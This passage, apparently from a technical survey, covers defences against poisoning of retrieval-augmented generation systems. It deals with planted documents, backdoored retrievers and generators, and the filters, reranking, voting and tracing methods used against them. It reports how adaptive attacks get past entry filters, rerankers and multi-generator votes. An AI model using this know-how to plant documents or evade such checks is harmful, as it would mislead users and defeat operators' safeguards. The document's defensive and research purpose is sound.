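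Retraining is harder when the downloaded model's value comes from data the operator doesn't have, such as thousands of medical conversations. One compromise is Fine-mixing, which *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) used as a baseline. The operator replaces a random half of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean examples. This removes more of the attacker's changes than clean fine-tuning alone, but also more of the specialist training. Fine-mixing also needs a clean model with the same architecture, and *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that the original base is often unavailable for models from public repositories.

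Relying on filters around a suspect model looks like a poor substitute for repairing it. The DisarmRAG attack still succeeded 90% of the time when Dai and colleagues combined the altered retriever with keyword search, and 89% when they filtered out unusual-looking documents. TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved documents and discards suspicious ones, cut the average success rate to 22%, but the rate rose to 72% after Dai and colleagues adapted the planted document. Against RAGLeak, three detectors that monitor queries or outputs lowered the success rate by at most ten percentage points.

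## Protecting the running system

Checking a model before installing it does not stop planted documents. Suppose an operator runs an untampered retriever and generator, and an attacker has written a page with a false support address. For the attack to work, the page must enter the corpus, rank among the top results and lead the generator to repeat the address. The operator can intervene at each step, but the attacker has the same public models and can often test the page against a copy of the defence before planting it.

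### Controlling who can write to the corpus

The most dependable defence is to keep the attacker's document out of the corpus. Access control checks who is adding a document rather than what it says, so knowing the retriever doesn't help an attacker get past it. Mu and colleagues list access control among the input-side defences for RAG systems.

A company could let only a few employees edit its official pages, and store customer emails, forum posts and web pages in a separate collection. The system would then search only the official pages when a user asks for the support address. This defense fails if the attacker steals one of those employees' accounts. It also can't protect a system whose purpose is to search outsiders' text, such as an email assistant.

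Human review of new documents offers limited protection. Qian asked ten annotators with research experience in language processing to rate 600 documents. They flagged as suspicious 83% of HotFlip's gibberish documents, 57% of PoisonedRAG's, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of genuine ones. If those rates held for 1,000 submissions that included five SilentRetrieval documents, reviewers would flag about 73 genuine documents and probably no more than one of the five planted ones.

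The annotators judged how suspicious the text looked and didn't check whether its claims were true. An employee who knows the real support address would spot a false one immediately, so operators should choose reviewers who know the subject.

### Filtering documents at entry

Software can screen documents automatically. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text of *n* tokens is:

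perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 28 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. In Qian's tests, genuine Natural Questions passages averaged 28.4, Joint-GCG documents 156 and HotFlip documents 847. A filter that rejected anything above 50 caught 94% of Joint-GCG's documents but only 9% of SilentRetrieval's, which averaged 32.4. It also rejected nearly 5% of the genuine passages, which would mean almost 50,000 false alarms in a corpus of a million passages.

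Perplexity filters fail most clearly against text that a language model wrote without further optimisation. *TriShieldRAG* reports an earlier test on PoisonedRAG in which the filter's AUROC was 25% on Natural Questions and 12% on MS MARCO. Both are worse than random guessing, so the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones. A duplicate filter removed none of them because the language model had worded each one differently.

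Meaningless text can have fairly low perplexity. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues found that a filter struggled to distinguish their attack's meaningless documents from genuine text on one dataset, although it easily recognised documents produced by HotFlip.

A norm filter rejects documents whose vectors are longer than any genuine one, and is relevant only to dot-product retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a perplexity filter on E5 and a norm filter on Contriever-MS, and both filtered out ordinary GASLITE passages. Attacks adapted to the perplexity filter kept most of their success. An attack adapted to the norm filter reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions on a subject, compared with almost none for simpler attacks and 99.9% for GASLITE on the same retriever without a filter.

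The norm filter probably held up better because the attack on Contriever-MS depends heavily on vector length, so shortening the vector also lowers the score. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect attackers could improve on the 9.6%. Both filters are still worth having because they run once per document and add no delay to queries.

How well a filter for unusual words works depends on what else the corpus contains. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted documents about subjects such as bypassing a login among Wikipedia articles and among posts from a computer security forum. A rare-word detector had an F1 score of 0.40 on Wikipedia but 0.01 on the forum, where genuine posts use the same vocabulary as the planted documents. The F1 score combines the share of planted documents caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

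### Combining keyword and vector search

If the page gets into the corpus, the search method can still keep it out of the results. Hybrid search combines the retriever's similarity score with a keyword score, usually from BM25. BM25 rewards a document for containing the question's words, especially rare ones. Thornton combined the scores as follows:

score = α · vector score + (1 − α) · keyword score

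For each question, the software first rescales both scores to range from 0 to 1. The next table shows how this affects two kinds of planted document, using invented scores and an α of 0.5.

| Document | Vector score | Keyword score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| String optimised for the retriever | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Genuine answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Relevant passage with a false sentence added | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

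The string has the highest vector score but falls well behind once keyword matches count toward the ranking. The false passage stays ahead because it contains the question's words.

The published experiments fit this pattern. Thornton made 50 gradient-based attacks on the security forum's 67,941 documents. Each attack planted two documents and succeeded if both reached the top five. The success rate was 38% against vector search and zero against hybrid search, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In Qian's tests of SilentRetrieval, by contrast, hybrid search lowered the top-10 appearance rate only from 84.6% to 79.2%.

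The main reason is probably the text each attack starts from. SilentRetrieval edits the passage the retriever already ranks first for the question, so the result usually shares many of the question's words. Thornton's attack optimised its documents only for vector similarity. The measures also differ, and getting two documents into the top five is harder than getting one into the top ten. Thornton's vector search returned at least one of the pair in 72% of attacks, but the study gives no equivalent figure for hybrid search.

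Hybrid search also didn't keep planted documents out of the results for every corpus. In 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, it returned both planted documents every time, just as vector search did. A general encyclopedia has little text about bypassing a login, so even a poor match for such a question can reach the top five results.

An attacker who accounts for both kinds of search can do much better. When Thornton tested this on a sample of 2,000 forum posts, both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attempts at every value of α. Thornton reports a success rate of 20% to 44% because that measure also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most ordinary questions. By the same measure, the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time against vector search alone. These results show that the drop from 38% to zero applies only to attackers who ignore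 the keyword score. They don't show that hybrid search helps attackers, because the small sample made the later test easier.

Hybrid search is still a sensible default. Mu and colleagues describe it as the mainstream approach, and operators adopt it to improve search quality, so the added protection takes almost no extra work. Thornton didn't measure whether the tested values of α made ordinary results better or worse.

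A larger corpus makes planted documents compete with more passages, but this is also a weak defence. When Qian expanded the corpus from 100,000 to 21 million passages, SilentRetrieval's top-10 appearance rate fell from 86% to 74% and its answer success rate from 60% to 42%.

### Reranking the results

A planted document needs more than a well-placed vector to get past a reranker, which reads it together with the question. Qian measured how much this helped against SilentRetrieval:

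| Search system | Top-10 appearance rate | Answer success rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 84.6% | 57.5% | None |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | 52.3% | Not reported |
| Vector search and reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% | 120 ms |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% | 120 ms |
| Same, with an adaptive attack | 71.6% | 44.1% | 120 ms |

The reranker helped more than keyword search, but the planted document still reached the top ten for two-thirds of questions. A reranker scores documents by their relevance to the question, and a page about the support address is highly relevant even if the address it gives is wrong.

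Many rerankers are also public, so an attacker can use the reranker's score when optimizing a malicious document. In Qian's test, this recovered about a quarter of the attack success that hybrid search and the reranker had removed. Each document took 51 minutes to make instead of 15, but that is unlikely to deter an attacker who needs only one.

A reranker ten times as large lowered the appearance rate for vector search from 73.2% to 68.4% and added 340 milliseconds of latency instead of 120. Qian tested adaptive attacks only against the smallest reranker, which the attacker had matched exactly.

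### ProGRank

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) uses the retriever's own gradients to look for scores that depend on only a few tokens. For each question and passage, it repeats the scoring 20 times, randomly hiding some of the passage's tokens and switching off some of the retriever's internal units, and each time computes the gradient of the score with respect to a small group of the retriever's weights. The gradients should be similar across runs if many parts of the passage support the score. If a few carefully chosen tokens produce most of it, hiding them should change the gradient sharply.

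ProGRank measures how well the gradients *g* agree:

consistency = ‖mean of *g*‖ / √(mean of ‖*g*‖²)

Four runs that all give the gradient (1, 0) have a consistency of 1. If two runs give (1, 0) and two give (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the consistency is the length of that mean, 0.71. ProGRank subtracts two penalties from the passage's score, one for low consistency and one for runs that deviate far from the mean. It applies these penalties most strongly to high-scoring passages, since only those can reach the generator.

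Yin and colleagues tested three attacks that optimise text: white-box PoisonedRAG, LIAR and Joint-GCG. Without a defence, the average answer success rate, as judged by a language model, was 91% on HotpotQA, 76% on Natural Questions and 89% on MS MARCO. With the ProGRank defence, it was zero on all three datasets. When the attacks were adapted to account for ProGRank, the averages stayed below 5%.

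These are the best results for any defence at the retrieval stage, but they come from an easy setting. For each question, the retriever searched only 50 genuine passages, compared with millions in a full corpus. All the attacks also used optimised text, which ProGRank is designed to detect. A relevant passage with one false sentence may have a stable score and so escape detection.

ProGRank also made some answers worse when there was no attack. The F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 0.44 to 0.30, while the scores on the other two datasets changed by less than their margins of error. Each question took 4.7 seconds on average with ProGRank, compared with 0.9 seconds with GRADA, a rival reranking method. GRADA reduced the HotpotQA score further, but it left answer success rates of 3% to 8%, so an operator who cares about speed might reasonably prefer it.

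### Training the retriever to reject attack documents

Adversarial training is meant to make the retriever itself harder to fool. The developer generates attack documents and uses them as negatives (wrong answers) in contrastive training, so the retriever learns to score them lower.

Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They took 7,000 questions with their correct passages from MS MARCO, made one attack document for each pair, and fine-tuned the retriever SimLM. Across six datasets, their attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 50% to about 46%. Search quality rose very slightly.

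That is a small gain, and it may not last against an attacker who downloads the retrained model and computes new documents for it. The researchers don't say whether they recomputed their documents. Developers of other neural networks usually alternate between attacking and retraining many times, and 7,000 examples is a modest start. An operator who keeps the retrained weights secret would also get whatever protection private fine-tuning provides.

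### Answering from each document separately

Once a planted document reaches the generator, the operator can still limit its influence. In an ordinary RAG system, the generator reads all the retrieved documents together, so one persuasive document can affect how the generator interprets the rest. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence described in *TriShieldRAG*, has the generator answer from each document separately and then combines the answers.

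The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten documents. Seven lead to answer A, two to B and one to C. An attacker who wants B gets the most from each planted document by replacing one that supports A:

| Documents replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | B |

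A still wins by 5 to 4 after two replacements, but three put B ahead by 5 to 4. In general, if A has *a* votes and its closest rival has *b*, A is certain to win after *m* replacements when

*a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or *m* < (*a* − *b*)/2

Here (7 − 2)/2 is 2.5, so A still wins after any two replacements. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker has the weights of every model in the system, because each document affects only its own vote. The real method has to combine written answers that may be worded differently, so its certificate is more complicated.

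The guarantee depends on how many genuine documents give the same answer. If only one page in the results gives the company's support address and the other nine lead to "I don't know", that address has one vote and a single planted document can tie with it. To guarantee that the right address wins against one planted document, at least three genuine results must give it. PoisonedRAG normally plants five pages per question, so an operator could strengthen the vote by limiting how many results can come from the same author.

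Voting also works less well for questions that draw on several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, because a generator that reads one document at a time may never get enough information to answer them.

### When the certificate doesn't apply

The certificate assumes that the attacker controls at most two of the ten documents. An attacker who alters the retriever can break this assumption by choosing all ten. Then *m* is 10 in the formula, and B can win by 10 votes to 0.

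An attacker who alters the retriever may not need to plant any documents. The altered retriever could return ten genuine but outdated pages that all give the company's old address. The software would then count the votes correctly and still report the wrong answer. The operator therefore has to use provenance checks and testing to establish that the retriever is trustworthy before relying on the certificate.

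A backdoored generator breaks the guarantee in another way. It produces all ten answers, and a trigger in the user's question is present every time, so the backdoor can change every vote even if all ten documents are sound.

### How well voting works in practice

Qian tested a majority vote against SilentRetrieval, which plants one document per question. The vote cut the attack's answer success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five retrieved documents, and to 31.4% with ten. One document can win this often only if the genuine ones don't agree on an answer, probably because many of them don't contain it.

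Each document needs its own generator run, so Qian measured five times the usual delay with five documents and ten times with ten. An operator with enough hardware could shorten the delay by doing the runs in parallel, but this would not reduce the total computation. Adding hybrid search and a reranker brought the success rate down to 25.6% with five documents and 21.3% with ten, at six and eleven times the usual delay.

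Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG more broadly, using six generators, three datasets and five black-box attacks that each plant one document. Without a defence, the attacks' answer success rates ranged from 34% to 99%. With RobustRAG, they ranged from 3% to 22% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and from 9% to 44% on HotpotQA. None of the attackers knew which defence the system used.

The other defences in the study gave less consistent protection. Rewording the user's question had little effect. AstuteRAG, which prompts the generator to reconcile the retrieved documents with what it learned in training, reduced the attack success rate to 4–12% on GPT-5.2, but the rate still reached 86% on Mistral-7B. Like prompts that tell the generator to verify its sources, this method probably wouldn't help with private facts that the generator never learned.

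The choice of generator also matters, although rankings depend on how researchers measure harm. Thornton tested five generators in 15 scenarios, giving them documents that contained malicious instructions. Measured by word matching, the attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. But word matching can count answers that mention the planted text without recommending it. A model that judged the safety of the answers found violations in only 1 of Claude's, 5 of GPT-5.3's and 14 of Llama 4's.

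### Looking for documents that push the same answer

TRACE treats agreement between documents as a possible sign of an attack, whereas a vote treats it as a sign that the answer is right. The method, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses the generator's gradients to find the words in each document that most influence its answer. If the same influential words keep appearing across the retrieved documents, TRACE raises an alert before the generator replies. It requires the generator's weights, so public weights can also help defenders.

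At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks, averaged over three generators and three datasets, and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The check took about one second per question with two of the generators and about nine seconds with the third.

TRACE raises false alarms most often when several genuine documents support the right answer. On 17 questions with at least three such documents, it raised an alert in 39% of tests. It also can't detect an attack that uses a single document, because at this setting the same words have to stand out in at least four of the five results.

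### Why layers can fail together

Operators often combine defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three independent checks each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, get past all three. But if all three checks miss the same attacks, 20% still get through.

*TriShieldRAG* tests a system with three layers of defence. Software screens documents at entry, a reranker favours trusted sources, and three generators from different vendors vote on the answer. The test used the full Natural Questions corpus and five planted documents for each of 100 questions. The three layers reduced the original PoisonedRAG attack's answer success rate from 79% to 1%.

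An attacker who knew about the entry screening, however, got all 500 documents past it with a superficial change that required neither access to the retriever nor any change to the false claims. The modified attack succeeded 56% of the time against an undefended system, somewhat less often than the original, and 62% of the time against the full defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 86% without the defence and 85% with it. Nearly all of the original protection must therefore have come from the entry screening.

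The vote failed because all three generators read the same documents. Misleading documents can cause all three to answer wrongly, so using generators from different vendors doesn't make their votes independent. Agreement among the generators reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack's success rate approached 99%. An operator who treated unanimous answers as more reliable would have been most confident in the wrong answers.

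In tests, the reranker and the vote worked until planted documents made up 21%, 25% or 56% of the results, depending on the corpus. The team had expected the limit to be 50%. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted document among five results and 42% of the time with two. Isolating the documents, as RobustRAG does, addresses this problem more directly than adding generators does.

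These results are a good reason to distrust a defence tested only on older attacks. According to Thornton, RAG Security Bench (2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences and found that combining defences worked better than using one alone but still left some risk. Yin and colleagues cite benchmark evidence that adaptive attacks can weaken many existing defences. The reported rates for defences that have not been defeated may therefore partly reflect how hard researchers have tried to defeat them.

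### Tracing a false answer to its source

Some planted documents will get past every check, so operators also need a way to find them afterwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues present RAGForensics in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). It starts when a user reports a wrong answer.

The software retrieves the top documents for the user's question again. It uses a language model to check whether each one supports the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It removes the documents that do and repeats the search, because removing them may bring other planted documents into the results. It stops when it has found *k* documents that don't support the answer.

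RAGForensics correctly classified at least 97.4% of documents as planted or genuine in tests of three attacks on three datasets, with 50 reported answers for each combination. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine documents and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Its accuracy stayed at 96% or higher when the attacker designed documents to mislead it. The perplexity filters used for comparison missed every planted document on Natural Questions.

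Tracing is easier than filtering because the user's report shows which answer to look for. The method therefore can't find documents that produce varied wrong answers, and it doesn't protect people who received the false address before someone complained.

RAGForensics also can't distinguish a malicious document from an honest mistake, since both can support the same wrong answer. A dishonest user could report a correct answer as wrong and cause the system to delete genuine pages. Operators can avoid this by quarantining flagged documents until a person has checked them. If they also record who added each document, they can use one confirmed attack to find everything else from the same source.

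RAGForensics attributes a wrong answer to the generator's own knowledge if the answer stays wrong after the operator has removed every document that supports it. But an altered generator, or an altered retriever that hides the right evidence, would produce the same result. Repeating the question with the official versions of both models could help tell these cases apart.

Operators can look for planted documents before anyone complains. Thornton tested scoring each document by the share of its retrievals that come from sensitive questions. At a setting that wrongly flagged one genuine document in 10,000, this method caught 67% of planted documents on Wikipedia and 17% on the security forum. A genuine page about the support address would also score high, so operators would still have to check each flagged document.

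### Matching defences to attacks

Some entries in this table are inferences from how each defence works, because most of these studies tested only planted documents. The last two rows show measures from earlier sections for comparison.

| Defence | Planted documents | Altered retriever | Altered generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who can write to the corpus | Strong, even if the attacker knows the models | Keeps out planted text, but the retriever can still promote or hide genuine documents | No protection |
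| Perplexity and norm filters | Useful against crude optimised text, weaker against adaptive attacks | No protection if the corpus is genuine | No protection |
| Hybrid search | Strong in one test against text optimised only for vectors, weak against relevant passages | Limited: DisarmRAG still succeeded 90% of the time | No protection |
| Separate reranker | Modest | Can demote irrelevant results but can't restore missing ones | No protection |
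| ProGRank | Strong in small tests against optimised text | Unreliable if it uses the altered weights | No protection |
| Adversarial training | Slight in the one preliminary test | No evidence that it removes a backdoor | No protection |
| Separate answers and a vote | Guaranteed while planted documents stay below the limit | Guarantee fails | Guarantee fails |
| Vote among different generators | Weak when all of them read the same documents | Weak for the same reason | May outvote one altered generator |
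| Tracing after a report | Strong for a specific false answer | May show that no document is to blame | May show that no document is to blame |
| Permissions on what each user can retrieve | Don't prevent false answers | Don't prevent false answers | Limit leaks to documents the user can already read |
| Provenance checks and model testing | No protection | Partial | Partial |
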